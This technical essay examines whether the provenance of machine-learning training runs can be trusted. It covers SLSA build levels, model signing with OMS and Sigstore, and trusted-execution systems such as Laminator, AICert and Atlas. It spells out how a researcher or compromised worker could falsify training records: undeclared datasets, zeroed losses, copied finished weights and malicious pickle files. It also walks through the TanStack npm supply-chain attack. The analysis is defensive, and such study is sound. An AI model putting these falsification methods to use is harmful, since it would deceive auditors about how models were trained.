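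This works only for parameters that the control plane can interpret. An earlier version of the guidance, SLSA's *Verifying build platforms*, includes the question of which external parameters the control plane processes and which the build environment processes. In a typical training job, the control plane handles the container image and the number of nodes, and passes everything else to the script as text. SLSA suggests that parameters may be too detailed if people find it hard to say what they should be. A training job with fifty command-line options has this problem. SLSA recommends that the build read its commands from a configuration file in the source repository.

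### A run with 200 undeclared steps

Suppose a researcher declares a run of 20,000 steps on a named dataset. Each step uses 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. That makes

4,096 × 8,192 = 33,554,432 tokens per step,

and, over 20,000 steps, 671,088,640,000 tokens, or about 6.7 × 10¹¹. For 200 of those steps the workers use sequences from a second dataset that the declaration doesn't mention. The batch size and sequence length stay the same.

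The 200 steps are 1 percent of the run. They contain 819,200 sequences, or about 6.7 billion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is as much text as 50,000 books of 100,000 words each.

| Saved field | Declared run | Run with 200 undeclared steps |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Samples consumed | 81,920,000 | 81,920,000 |
| Tokens, from the fields above | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 6.7 × 10¹¹ |
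| Operations, for a model with 7 billion parameters | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Dataset in the saved arguments | Declared dataset | Declared dataset |
| Final learning rate | Value set by schedule | Same value |
| Data loader's position | End of the declared sequence | Depends on how the script read the extra data |
| Logged loss | One set of values | Probably slightly different values |
| Digest of the weights | One value | A different value |

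(The operations row uses a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token.)

The first six fields agree because they describe quantities or settings. A sample counter adds 4,096 at each step whichever dataset the sequences came from, and the operation formula uses only the model's design and the sequence lengths. Nobody has to falsify these fields to make them match, because an unmodified Megatron-LM counter would give the same correct totals for both runs.

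The digest does change, since different data produce different weights. But to notice the change, a reader would need the digest from the declared run, which never happened. Loss values are slightly more useful. If the second dataset were very different from the first, such as computer code instead of encyclopedia articles, the loss might jump for 200 steps. But loss also jumps in runs with accurate records, and the worker writes the log, so it could falsify the loss values.

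The data loader's saved position might expose the researcher. If the loader for the declared dataset did not advance during the 200 steps while the sample counter kept rising, its saved position would be 819,200 sequences behind the counter. A gap that large would be a good reason to investigate. Agreement between the two would prove much less, because both come from the same workers. Finding the 200 steps reliably would require recomputing part of the run.

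A platform's own provenance would differ depending on how the second dataset got into the job. If the researcher added it with a command-line option, the control plane received P′, and a verifier that expects P rejects the weights. If the script at the approved commit names the dataset, the provenance is accurate and the reviewers missed a line of code. If the workers picked it up from somewhere else at runtime, the parameters and the commit both match the approved ones. The dataset might also be missing from the list of dependencies, because SLSA doesn't require that list to be complete even at Level 3.

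### Values that are wrong at input

The simplest way to produce a false record requires no change to any program. The researcher leaves the second dataset out of the configuration, so DeepSpeed receives an incomplete dictionary, Megatron-LM saves incomplete arguments, and the tracker displays them. A reader who finds the same list in all three places may take this as confirmation, but each copy comes from the same configuration.

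A saved argument usually identifies a dataset by its path, such as /data/web_v3. If someone adds files to that folder after reviewers approve it, the recorded path is still correct even though the data has changed. A digest of the files would reveal the change, as long as it was computed from the files the workers actually read.

### Values changed in memory or on saving

Changes in memory can alter the run or only its record. The learning rate usually exists in at least two places: the saved arguments and the optimizer that applies it. If the script lowers the optimizer's copy at step 12,000, the model trains differently, but the saved arguments may keep the old value. Changing a counter that only the record uses makes the record false without affecting training.

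Ordinary software often changes values in memory. AMD's *Checkpoint management* describes an option in Primus, AMD's training framework, that automatically resumes a run from its latest checkpoint by adjusting Megatron-LM's loading and fine-tuning settings. The saved arguments then legitimately differ from the ones the researcher submitted, so a platform couldn't treat every difference as tampering.

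The script can also change what gets recorded when it saves. DeepSpeed takes the tag and client_state from its caller, and NVIDIA's library takes the operation total the same way, so the saved values can differ from the ones the worker used in training. Anyone with write access to the folder can later replace the file, and the "latest" file and trainer_state.json are short enough to edit by hand.

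People do alter these records after training, sometimes just to tidy up. The commit *Remove training artifacts*, by nmkhokhlov, deleted 13 files from a model's repository on Hugging Face, including trainer_state.json, the saved training arguments, eight files of random-number state and DeepSpeed's "latest" file, whose only line was global_step904. The title suggests a clean-up, and there's no sign that anyone meant to hide anything. The repository keeps its history, so a visitor can still see that line. If the owner had deleted the files before uploading the model, the repository would have no trace of them.

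### Honest errors

A resumed run can start from the wrong weights. In NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge, the researcher can choose which checkpoint to load, overriding the iteration number in the text file. If that checkpoint doesn't exist, the run by default continues with random weights instead of stopping. Someone who mistypes the path to a starting model could therefore train from scratch while the configuration still lists a starting model. When loading fails in DeepSpeed, it returns an empty value instead of a path, and the script has to check for this.

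The planned length of a run may also differ from its actual length. OLMo-core's hard_stop setting ends training early without changing the declared maximum, so that short experiments can follow the learning-rate schedule of a full run. A model whose configuration gives a maximum of 20,000 steps could therefore have trained for only 5,000. Primus has an option to skip the final checkpoint at shutdown, so the newest saved counter can be lower than the number of steps the job completed.

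Some fields share a name but mean different things. In DeepSpeed's configuration, train_batch_size is the total for one step across all GPUs. In the Trainer, it is the batch that one process loads at a time. Suppose the run above used 32 workers, each taking 8 sequences at a time and adding up the gradients from 16 such batches before updating the weights. DeepSpeed's value would be 32 × 8 × 16 = 4,096, and the Trainer's would be 8. Multiplying the Trainer's value by the number of steps and the sequence length would give about 1.3 billion tokens, too low by a factor of 512.

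Resuming with a different batch size can also make a counter wrong. When an old checkpoint lacks a sample count, Megatron-LM estimates it as the iteration number times the current batch size. Suppose a run used 4,096 sequences per step for its first 10,000 steps, then resumed on half as many GPUs with 2,048 per step. The true count is 40,960,000, but the estimate is 20,480,000. Megatron-LM also uses this number to decide where to continue in the data, so the remaining 10,000 steps would probably repeat sequences the model had already seen.

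The operation total can omit all the operations from earlier in a run. In TevenLeScao's change to Megatron, reloading a model saved before the counter existed sets its past operations to zero, and the pull request compares this to how consumed samples were already handled. If the first half of the 20,000-step run used the older software, the final total would be about 1.4 × 10²² operations instead of 2.8 × 10²². A researcher could also have saved the lower number on purpose to make the run look half its size, and the checkpoint would be identical.

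## Does signing the metadata inside the job make it trustworthy?

If a training job signs its own metadata, a reader can detect later changes and find out which account signed. The signature doesn't show that the metadata was correct to begin with, because code that can write a false step count can also sign it.

### Unchanged, signed and true

Verifying a signature takes a message, the signature and a public key. If they match, someone able to use the private key signed exactly that message. Verification doesn't compare the message with the training run, so a false message passes as easily as a true one.

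Suppose the rank 0 worker in the earlier run with 200 undeclared steps signs the finished checkpoint folder, including the saved arguments, which list only the declared dataset.

| Question | What a verifier compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the files unchanged since signing? | Signed digests with fresh digests of the files | Yes |
| Who signed them? | Identity of the signer with the expected identity | The lab's training job |
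| Is the list of datasets complete? | Nothing | It isn't, and verification still succeeds |

Readers tend to believe a file because they trust the lab whose identity signed it. That inference holds only if the lab controlled what its identity signed. If a worker can use the signing key, so can every library it loads, and the lab's signature may end up on a number that nobody at the lab has seen. SLSA's Level 3 rule on signing secrets exists for this reason.

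### What an OMS signature covers

Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library for signing models in April 2025, together with NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Two months later Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, turned its signature format into a standard called OMS. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the library, signing and verifying work like this:

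1. The library computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, or of separate pieces of very large files. It skips files that belong to git.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list of file paths and their digests.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a certificate, a hardware signing device or Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to store keys.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the weights stay as they were.
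5. A verifier checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the two lists.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a producer signs each file separately, users can mix signed files that were never meant to go together, such as the weights from one run and the configuration from another. One signature over the whole list avoids this problem. When Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted its config.json, the verifier reported a signature mismatch. The clean-up commit that removed trainer_state.json and DeepSpeed's "latest" file from a Hugging Face repository would have caused the same mismatch with an earlier signature over that folder.

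The library hashes a file such as trainer_state.json like any other file in the folder, without checking the step count inside. The job's metadata can therefore end up signed without anybody having decided to vouch for it.

With Sigstore, the signer presents an identity token, a short signed statement from a login provider or a computing platform about who or what is asking. Sigstore's certificate authority returns a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity for about ten minutes, and a public log that nobody can edit records the signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training workflow itself obtain the certificate and sign the model. It describes how a developer could save a model with an ordinary line of code and have it signed automatically. The certificate's short lifetime limits the use of a stolen key, but a compromised worker can request a new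 certificate each time it signs something.

Signing identities also vary in how much information they give the verifier. An identity from GitHub's build service names a repository, a workflow file and a branch. One from Google Cloud names only a service account and its project, which many jobs could share. The library's list of platforms for automated signing doesn't include Slurm, so a job on a typical research cluster would probably use a stored key or certificate, which identifies only its owner.

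Sigstore says the project aims to let users check claims about a model's integrity and provenance themselves, without just trusting the trainer. Users can check integrity this way because anyone can hash a file. But hashing a file that contains a step count doesn't show whether the run took that many steps. The project's developers describe trusted provenance for training workflows as future work.

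### Putting training metadata into the signature

The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI, is an industry group whose members include Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Anthropic. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes extending OMS signatures into what it calls tamper-proof metadata records. It sorts claims about a model by form:

- An integrity claim gives the model's digest.
- A provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model.
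- A property claim gives some other fact, such as a score on a benchmark.

Every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". A consumer first decides whether to trust A, then validates the signature, and can then believe the content. If A is found to have made a false claim, the consumer trusts A less in future. OMS leaves room for such claims because its signed statement can take new fields. CoSAI gives the example of a model card, a structured description of a model, and says consumers could learn from an attestation whether the model had been trained on a particular dataset. In the paper's three levels of maturity, an organisation first signs the model as an opaque file, then links its signature to those of the models it builds on, and finally records structured information about the model's development, which software can check against a policy.

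This is a reasonable way to organise claims, but it relies entirely on trust in A. For dataset lists and step counts, the important question is how A learned the fact, and the scheme leaves the consumer to judge that from their general opinion of A. CoSAI also argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, for example both the infrastructure that generates a model and its claims and the infrastructure that signs them. Signing inside the job largely removes that protection, because an attacker who controls a worker already controls the system that generates the claims, and the signing service will accept the worker's request as genuine.

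CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, to shorten the period between training and release in which an insider could alter it unnoticed. It also suggests another attestation at publication. But the earliest possible signer is the training job itself, which is also where the false metadata would come from. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalog at publication since March 2025. Such a signature confirms that NVIDIA released those files but doesn't show what happened to them earlier.

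People working on the OMS format disagree about whether its signatures should include training metadata. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add training data sources, model version and hardware. ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the project's issue tracker, argues against expanding the signature to hold what other attestations can hold better. The main reason given is that attestations accumulate over a model's life, and if the signature covered a file that keeps growing, each addition would invalidate the signature. Separate attestations also help with provenance because they can have different signers. The training job can sign its loss values and the platform can sign the commit, so a reader can decide how much to trust each.

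### Signing inside and outside a software build

GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running software builds, offers a direct comparison. It runs each job in a workflow on its own virtual machine, and a developer can create a provenance attestation by adding one step to the end of the build job. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* puts this at SLSA Build Level 2. Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* explains that it can't reach Level 3 because the private key is on the same virtual machine as the developer's build steps, which might be able to access the key.

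To reach Level 3, a developer can use a reusable workflow, a shared set of steps that runs in separate jobs on separate machines.

| | Attestation made in the build's own job | Attestation made in an isolated job |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the signing key | Same machine as the build steps | Different machine |
| Can the build steps sign their own statement? | Possibly | No, if the isolation holds |
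| SLSA Build Level | 2 | Up to 3 |
| Who must be trustworthy | Everyone who can influence the build | Whoever controls the shared workflow |

Signing in the build's own job gives better protection than the table suggests. The certificate authority signs a certificate containing the repository, commit, workflow and branch, all copied from GitHub's identity token. A compromised build can rewrite the provenance document but not the certificate, so GitHub's verification tool checks the certificate and can ignore the document. Some people informally call this arrangement "Level 2+".

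Only the facts in the certificate get this protection. Engineer in Tokyo notes that these don't include the inputs a user types when starting a workflow, so a compromised build could misstate those inputs. For a training job, the certificate could reliably name the commit and the workflow, but the batch size, the samples consumed and the loss would be unprotected.

*SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept, applies the same tools to training. Its example workflow trains a model on the CIFAR10 image dataset and then generates provenance for it. *SLSA for Models in GitHub Actions* uses a Level 3 generator and shows the verifier's output for a PyTorch model, which includes a signature in the public log, a builder, a commit and the result "PASSED". To find out how many steps the model trained for, someone would still have to read the script at that commit and assume that it ran as written. The project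 leaves training on GPUs to future work, which excludes nearly every job that torchrun or Megatron-LM would start.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

A compromised job can use a legitimate signing identity to sign malicious output, as an attack on TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, showed in May 2026. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm, the main JavaScript registry, in about six minutes. All 84 carried valid provenance.

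According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker opened a pull request, a proposed code change, from their own copy of the repository. A workflow that measures package size ran the attacker's code automatically, with access to the project's cache of downloaded packages. The code stored a poisoned cache entry under the name the release workflow would look for. The attacker then emptied the pull request and closed it. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, and the release workflow started and restored the poisoned entry. The malicious code read the memory of the process running the job, found the identity token and used it to publish directly to npm.

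SLSA (2026) lists three main facts in the provenance: the builder was a GitHub-hosted runner, the repository was TanStack/router, and the workflow was release.yml on the main branch. All three were accurate. Rapid7 adds that the attacker never modified the publishing workflow, so comparing that file with the expected version would have shown nothing wrong either.

The provenance didn't record that the packages came from outside the workflow's publishing step. GitHub had skipped that step because the tests failed, and both release runs ended in failure. The provenance also had no field for the contents of the restored cache. SLSA says an alert on packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools don't check how a run ended. TanStack considers the failed tests lucky, since a more careful attacker could have left the tests working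 and published unnoticed for hours longer.

Kurmi (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, reported that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA disputes the level because npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2 and the build violated the Level 3 rules on caches, signing secrets and persistence between builds. A platform that met Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache. So the attack is strong evidence that a valid attestation doesn't prove a build was clean, but much weaker evidence against Level 3.

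A second case, three weeks later, is harder for SLSA's build rules to address. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that on 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to push malicious commits, bypassing code review, and then triggered the normal build workflows. At least 32 packages came out with valid provenance, because the pipeline really had built them. Isolation between builds gives little help here, because the malicious code was already in the source and the attacker didn't need to reach into another build. A policy that also required evidence of code review for each commit might have helped.

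CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the TanStack incident the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance, which would mean there were no documented cases in 2025. CybelAngel is a security vendor, and its claim depends on how thoroughly it searched. However, TanStack says attackers had already used the same memory-reading script in March 2025 against tj-actions/changed-files, a popular component of GitHub workflows.

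TanStack found that any code path in its release workflow could obtain a token that allowed it to publish. Similarly, if a training job signs its own checkpoints, any package that any of the 32 workers imports could use the job's signing rights.

### If the job is fully compromised

The conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* suggest testing whether someone who has completely taken over a build job can still get an attestation that verifiers will accept. Taken literally, this test is too strict, because even a Level 3 platform will sign the digest of whatever a compromised job outputs. SLSA's analysis of the TanStack attack acknowledges that an attacker with full control of the code in a trusted builder can still get conforming provenance. The test works better when applied to one field at a time, as the table does for a false step count.

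| Arrangement | Can a compromised worker get a false step count signed? |
|---|---|
| The worker can read a private key from a file | Yes, and it can keep the key |
| The key is in a hardware device that the worker can call | Yes, for as long as it can reach the device |
| The worker gets a Sigstore certificate with the job's identity | Yes, though the certificate's own fields stay accurate |
| torchrun's agent signs, in the worker's container | Yes, because both run under one account |
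| An isolated service signs the count it finds in the checkpoint | Yes |
| An isolated service signs only the commit and the output digest | No, because its statement contains no step count |

The hardware device is the arrangement most likely to mislead people. It stops anyone from copying the key, which people often take to be the whole problem, but a worker that can send the device a request still gets a valid signature.

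Moving the signer out of the job doesn't help by itself either. Suppose a lab runs a signing service on a separate machine, with its key properly protected, and the service reads the iteration number from each checkpoint file before signing the metadata. It would still sign whatever number the worker had written. SLSA Level 3 requires the control plane to generate or verify such a field, and copying it does neither. The signed number may be worse than an unsigned one, since readers will assume the service checked it.

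### Later changes and a named signer

Signing inside the job does protect the records from later changes by other people, and a defender can argue that it also gives readers somebody to hold responsible. Once the job has signed the folder, a model hub or a colleague with write access can't edit the saved arguments without breaking the signature. With an ordinary private key, however, the researcher could edit the file and sign again, and a reader who sees only the second version couldn't tell. Sigstore's public log makes this harder to hide because it keeps a record of the first signing, provided that someone monitors the log for repeat signings.

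Naming the signer is also useful, because a researcher who knowingly signs a false dataset list leaves evidence. But the signature names the account the job ran under, and someone else may have supplied the false value. For example, the attestations on the malicious TanStack packages named TanStack's own repository and contained nothing that pointed to the attacker.

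## Can the platform record the run instead of the job?

The platform can reliably record what happens outside the job's containers, including what the researcher submitted, which machines it allocated and which files the job left behind. The researcher can't change this record, but it doesn't show what the workers computed. Researchers have tried to capture some of that missing information by replacing the job's code with code that the platform operator controls, or by having the hardware or host system measure the software that runs.

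### What the control plane can observe

Suppose the administrators of the Slurm cluster in the earlier example add a recording service. It runs on their own machines, under an account that no job can use, and it signs one provenance record per job. Without asking the job for anything, it could include these facts:

| Fact | Where the platform gets it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted specification | The researcher's request | Whether the script used the values |
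| Container image digest | The image it fetched | What the job installed after starting |
| Nodes, GPUs, start and end times | Its own allocation | What the GPUs computed |
| Exit status | The daemon on each node | Whether a clean exit means a completed run |
| Files read from storage | The storage service's log | Whether they affected the weights |
| Files written to storage | The storage service's log | Where their contents came from |
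| Output digests | The files it collected and hashed | How the job made them |

The exit status is cheap to record, and a check on it would have drawn attention to the malicious TanStack packages.

For training, the storage log is probably the most useful addition. If the datasets are on a storage service outside the job, the service can log every file the job's account opened, including files from a dataset the researcher didn't declare. The log would miss data that arrived by another route, such as a download from the internet or files already on a node's disk.

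Cutting the job off from the network, which SLSA calls a hermetic build, closes one of those routes. The 0.1 draft required hermetic builds at its highest level, together with pinned dependencies and a complete list of them, but version 1.2 mentions these only as candidates for a future Level 4. The slides of *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* list "hermetic or tightly-controlled dependency resolution" as a Level 3 requirement, which is more than the specification requires.

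Even if a job's account can read only approved datasets, SLSA advises against treating that restriction as a substitute for a log. Access rules are hard to get right and tend to drift, so the specification calls for an explicit attestation about each artifact instead of an inference from the platform's configuration.

### What stays inside the workers

Much of what determines a model's behaviour exists only in the workers' memory. The storage log shows when the job opened each file, but not the order in which the workers used the data, which depends on a random seed and on code that shuffles the sequences after reading them. If the script lowers the learning rate at step 12,000, nothing outside the job records the change.

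The loss function is often only a few lines of Python. A script could read two datasets and multiply the loss by zero for every sequence from the second. A zero loss produces a zero gradient, so those sequences wouldn't change the weights. The job would still read both datasets in full and process them on the GPUs, so from the outside it would look like ordinary training on all the data.

Administrators have full access to every node, so they could in principle read a worker's memory from outside the container. But to find the learning rate, they would have to know where the researcher's own program stores it, and a dishonest script could leave a decoy value in memory.

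### A job that copies finished weights

A Level 3 platform could issue accurate provenance for the job that downloads finished weights and saves them under a new name. SLSA's model allows this because it defines a package as the output of a build and adds that the build "can be a no-op". SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* explains that the tenant may even supply the output digest, because any build could have produced a given artifact by copying it from its inputs.

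The researcher could hide the copying better by using the approved script, if that script loads any existing checkpoint when it starts, as PyTorch recommends. Before the run, the researcher puts the finished weights in the checkpoint folder with the step counter set to 20,000. The script loads them, finds that the run has already reached its last step, and saves them as its output without training. The commit, image and command line all match what the reviewers approved. If the storage log covers that folder, it shows that the job read a large checkpoint at the start. A platform that also blocked the network and recorded the digest of every input would list the finished weights among the dependencies.

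Honest runs load checkpoints too, because a long run usually takes several jobs and each one continues from the last. A reader can tell the two cases apart only if the platform treats the starting checkpoint as a dependency and links it to the provenance of the job that wrote it.

The start and end times give another check. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, makes a file of 14 gigabytes, which a job can copy in minutes. Training it for the declared 20,000 steps takes about 2.8 × 10²² operations. If each of the 32 GPUs sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that takes

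2.8 × 10²² ÷ (32 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.75 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 20 days. A job that ended after ten minutes can't have trained the model. But a job that ran for 20 days may have trained something else, thrown it away and saved the copied weights. Accurate platform provenance can therefore make the deception as expensive as the real run, but it can't prove that the run produced the weights.

Publishing the code and data doesn't prove where the weights came from either. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out that weights are generally not reproducible, so an auditor can't be sure that a set of weights came from a given set of inputs.

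### Replacing the researcher's code

On the platform that Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe, the researcher can't submit a training script. The name refers to an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the components that went into a trained model. A job goes through these steps:

1. The researcher sends a model file, a dataset and parameters such as the number of epochs through a web interface. There is no remote shell.
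2. A scheduler assigns the job to a worker node. "Worker" here means a machine that takes a whole job, not one of many processes in a job.
3. The worker runs the operator's own workflow in a container. The workflow uses TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and handles only classification and regression on tables and images.
4. The worker hashes the inputs and outputs, signs a record of the step, and then generates and signs the bill of materials.
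5. The platform stores the results where the researcher can read them but not change them.

The epoch count in this record is much better evidence than a step counter in a Megatron-LM checkpoint, because the operator's code ran the training loop. The record also makes copied weights visible. If a researcher uploaded finished weights as the starting model and asked for a single epoch, the record would contain the starting model's digest and the epoch count.

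Vandendriessche and colleagues measured the time needed to generate the record on one machine with a single NVIDIA RTX 3060 GPU. As they raised the number of epochs from 5 to 100, the mean training time rose from 13 to 231 seconds, while generating the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds. That is about 3 percent of the total time for the shortest runs and less than 0.2 percent for the longest.

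These timings come from runs that differed only in the number of epochs, so they don't show what happens with much larger files. The worker has to hash every file. At 2 gigabytes per second, that would take about 42 minutes for a 5-terabyte dataset, which is still short compared with a 20-day run.

The main drawback is that researchers can't run a custom script or a new framework until the operator has reviewed it and added it to the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that many standard training workflows rely on custom scripts and containers, and they describe their system as a proof of concept. The system also can't detect a dataset that is valid in form but poisoned or biased.

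An operator could apply the same idea to Megatron-LM by installing a reviewed version of its training script and letting researchers set only a fixed list of options. Options that name a file or a program would need special care, as torchrun's PYTHON_EXEC setting showed. This would suit a fine-tuning service better than a lab that changes its training code every week.

### Is AIBoMGen's signing key isolated enough?

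In AIBoMGen, the tenant has no steps but does supply a model file. A file in the format of Keras, TensorFlow's model-building library, can contain a "Lambda layer" that runs arbitrary code when a program loads it. The absence of tenant steps therefore may not be enough to satisfy Level 3's rule on keeping the signing key away from the tenant's steps.

Vandendriessche and colleagues use TensorFlow's safe loading mode and run jobs in read-only containers with few privileges. They leave open whether TensorFlow still allows custom code in saved models, and suggest a safer file format if it does. The worker node that loads the tenant's file also signs the record. If code hidden in the file ran and escaped its container, it could reach the signing key or at least request a signature.

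Level 3 also requires a secure management system for the key, and the paper mentions hardware security modules only as a way to reduce the risk. All records currently depend on one key pair, so its theft would put them all in doubt. The prototype therefore falls short of Level 3. A signing service on a separate machine would fix most of this if it took the parameters from the web interface and computed the digests from storage. It would still rely on the worker to report what happened during training.

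The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. If an independent operator ran it, the lab would not control the signer. But the lab would have to give the operator its data and weights, which many labs would probably refuse to do.

### What a measurement is

The alternative is to let the researcher's code run and identify it by its measurement, a hash of the software or configuration. If a launcher reports its own hash, an altered launcher can print the official value. To prevent this, a component beneath the software computes and signs the hash.

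One such component is the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security chip or a virtual version of one. It has registers that software can't set directly. Software can only add a measurement m to a register that holds the value R, and the TPM then replaces R with

R′ = hash(R followed by m).

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. For the registers that matter here, nobody can remove a measurement without restarting the machine.

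In a trusted execution environment, the processor also isolates a program's memory from the operating system and from anyone who administers the machine. Intel's SGX does this for a single program, in a protected area called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do it for a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. The hardware can sign a statement of the measurements, called a quote, and a reader can check the signature using the manufacturer's certificates.

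### What the four systems measure

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) measures the training script itself. It runs PyTorch inside an SGX enclave using Gramine, software that lets ordinary programs run in enclaves. The enclave's measurement covers the Python script and PyTorch. When the script opens its training data, a modified version of Python's file-opening function hashes the data while reading it into memory, so nobody can swap the file between the check and the use. After training, the enclave puts a digest of its output into a quote, which ties the trained model to the data, the architecture and the training configuration.

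Laminator's verifier has a list of known enclaves and the claims each may make, and it rejects everything else. Since a dataset's digest doesn't reveal what the dataset contains, Laminator also accepts certificates from trusted outsiders, such as an organisation that vouches for a standard dataset.

According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the company's AICert tool starts a virtual machine, and registers 0 to 13 of a TPM receive measurements while it boots. AICert then records hashes of the researcher's inputs in register 14 and runs Axolotl, a tool for fine-tuning language models. The company also says that the base image is fixed and open to public audit, and that the last two registers bind the inputs to the final weights. AICert then produces a model card that the TPM certifies.

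Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* claims that this lets providers prove that they didn't train a model on copyrighted or biased data. That doesn't follow for a fine-tuned model, because a digest of the existing model it started from identifies that model without revealing its training data.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) covers the whole path from data preparation to deployment. Its prototype works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines, and places a helper container beside the pipeline. The helper hashes every file that enters or leaves the pipeline and checks the inputs against known good values. A TDX attestation covers the pipeline's environment, and during training Atlas also records changes in weights, hyperparameters and configuration.

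At the end of each operation, Atlas signs a record that includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. Resumed runs need this link to connect each starting checkpoint to the job that wrote it. In preliminary tests on fine-tuning, Atlas added less than 8 percent to training time.

SLSA's draft Build Environment track measures the machine before it receives the tenant's job. Its first level requires signed provenance for the image the platform uses to start each environment. The second adds a signed statement that ties the boot measurement to the job's identifier. SLSA expects the third level to need a confidential VM in practice. A proposed SLSA revision allows a TPM at that level but strongly recommends a trusted execution environment.

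| System | What it hashes or measures | When | What the tenant's Python can do afterwards | Multi-node GPU training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Container image, input and output files | Around a fixed workflow | Nothing, unless a model file hides code | Not tested; one GPU |
| Laminator | Script, libraries, data, output model | At enclave start, on reading files, at the end | Only what a known script allows | Not tested; one CPU server |
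| AICert | Boot software, inputs, final weights | At boot, before and after fine-tuning | Only what Axolotl and its inputs allow | One virtual machine |
| Atlas | Environment, files in and out, training state | Before, during and after each operation | Change what the training hooks report | Future work |
| SLSA's draft track | Image, boot process, host | Before the job starts | Anything | Not defined |

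### What Python code can do after the measurement

A Python interpreter has the same digest whether the script it runs trains a model or copies one. An environment that meets the highest level of SLSA's draft could therefore run the copied-weights job and produce accurate attestations throughout. The version on SLSA's website describes that level as evidence of "continuous integrity" for the environment's whole lifetime, but this refers to protection against interference from the host system. SLSA's revised text is clearer because it excludes malicious software that has privileged access inside the environment.

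Atlas records more of what happens during training, but some of that information comes from the tenant's side. Spoczynski and colleagues connect Atlas to training code through PyTorch's hooks and Keras's callbacks, functions that the libraries call at set moments. Hooks run in the same process as the training script, so the script could remove one or restore the approved learning rate just before the hook reads it. The confidential VM can't prevent this because it protects the process from outsiders, and the script is already inside. Atlas's threat model includes dishonest producers, and its file records should expose an undeclared dataset that passes through the pipeline, but they would probably miss data that the script generates or downloads itself.

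AICert avoids much of the problem by running a fixed program. Laminator lets the researcher write any script, but changing one line changes the enclave's measurement, and the verifier rejects the quote until someone reviews the new version and adds it to the list. In practice this brings back AIBoMGen's restriction, because somebody still has to approve the code. But the processor enforces the restriction, so a reader doesn't have to trust the operator's administrators to enforce it.

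Reviewers also have to look for inputs that act as code. Python's pickle format, which many PyTorch checkpoints use, can run commands when a program loads a file. If an approved script loads a pickle file from the researcher, the file's commands run inside the enclave, and the enclave's measurement is still the approved one. Gramine has a similar gap by design, because it checks the contents of "trusted" files but lets a program open "allowed" files without any check. An approved enclave should never take code from an allowed file.

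Vandendriessche and colleagues propose "safe trainers" as a longer-term solution, in which framework developers would let outside tools monitor training through a standard interface. According to them, no framework does this yet. A researcher who could modify the framework would defeat the monitoring unless something also measured the framework.

### Four nodes and 32 GPUs

None of the four measured systems has been shown to work for a training job across several GPU nodes. Duddu and colleagues used one server and listed no GPU, and their largest model had 14.7 million parameters, about 1/475 the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. They argue that the design would also work on other trusted hardware, and that chip makers now support efficient training inside trusted execution environments.

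Spoczynski and colleagues are more cautious about accelerators. They name GPU attestation as a gap and say that job schedulers on older high-performance clusters often lack the monitoring Atlas would need. They do cite experiments that fine-tuned models like Llama 2 in SGX and TDX with less than 10 percent overhead. They leave support for several nodes to future work.

SLSA's draft is the least helpful here, because its section on distributed builds is empty and the proposed revision has no such section. Both versions also require a hosted build platform and leave bare-metal environments, where jobs run directly on physical machines, to a possible later version, although many large training clusters work that way.

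Besides being measured separately, the four nodes would have to check one another's quotes before exchanging gradients. In ordinary data-parallel training, the 32 workers average their gradients at every step, so the eight workers on one node supply a quarter of each update. A single unmeasured node could train on undeclared data and affect every copy of the model. The nodes would also have to protect the traffic between them, which PyTorch sends unencrypted, and repeat the checks whenever torchrun restarts with different nodes. The GPUs do nearly all the computation, so they would need attestation as well.

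### Who must be trustworthy

Laminator treats everything outside the enclave as hostile, including the operating system and the people who run the machine. Readers still have to trust the chip manufacturer and any outsider who certifies a dataset. With AICert, they may also have to trust the cloud provider, because the TPM on a rented virtual machine is often a virtual one supplied by the provider's own software. SLSA's draft treats the provider as fully trusted in that arrangement. Even at the draft's highest level, the control plane is still trusted. It checks the attestations, and its operators may have a back door into the environment, for example through SSH.

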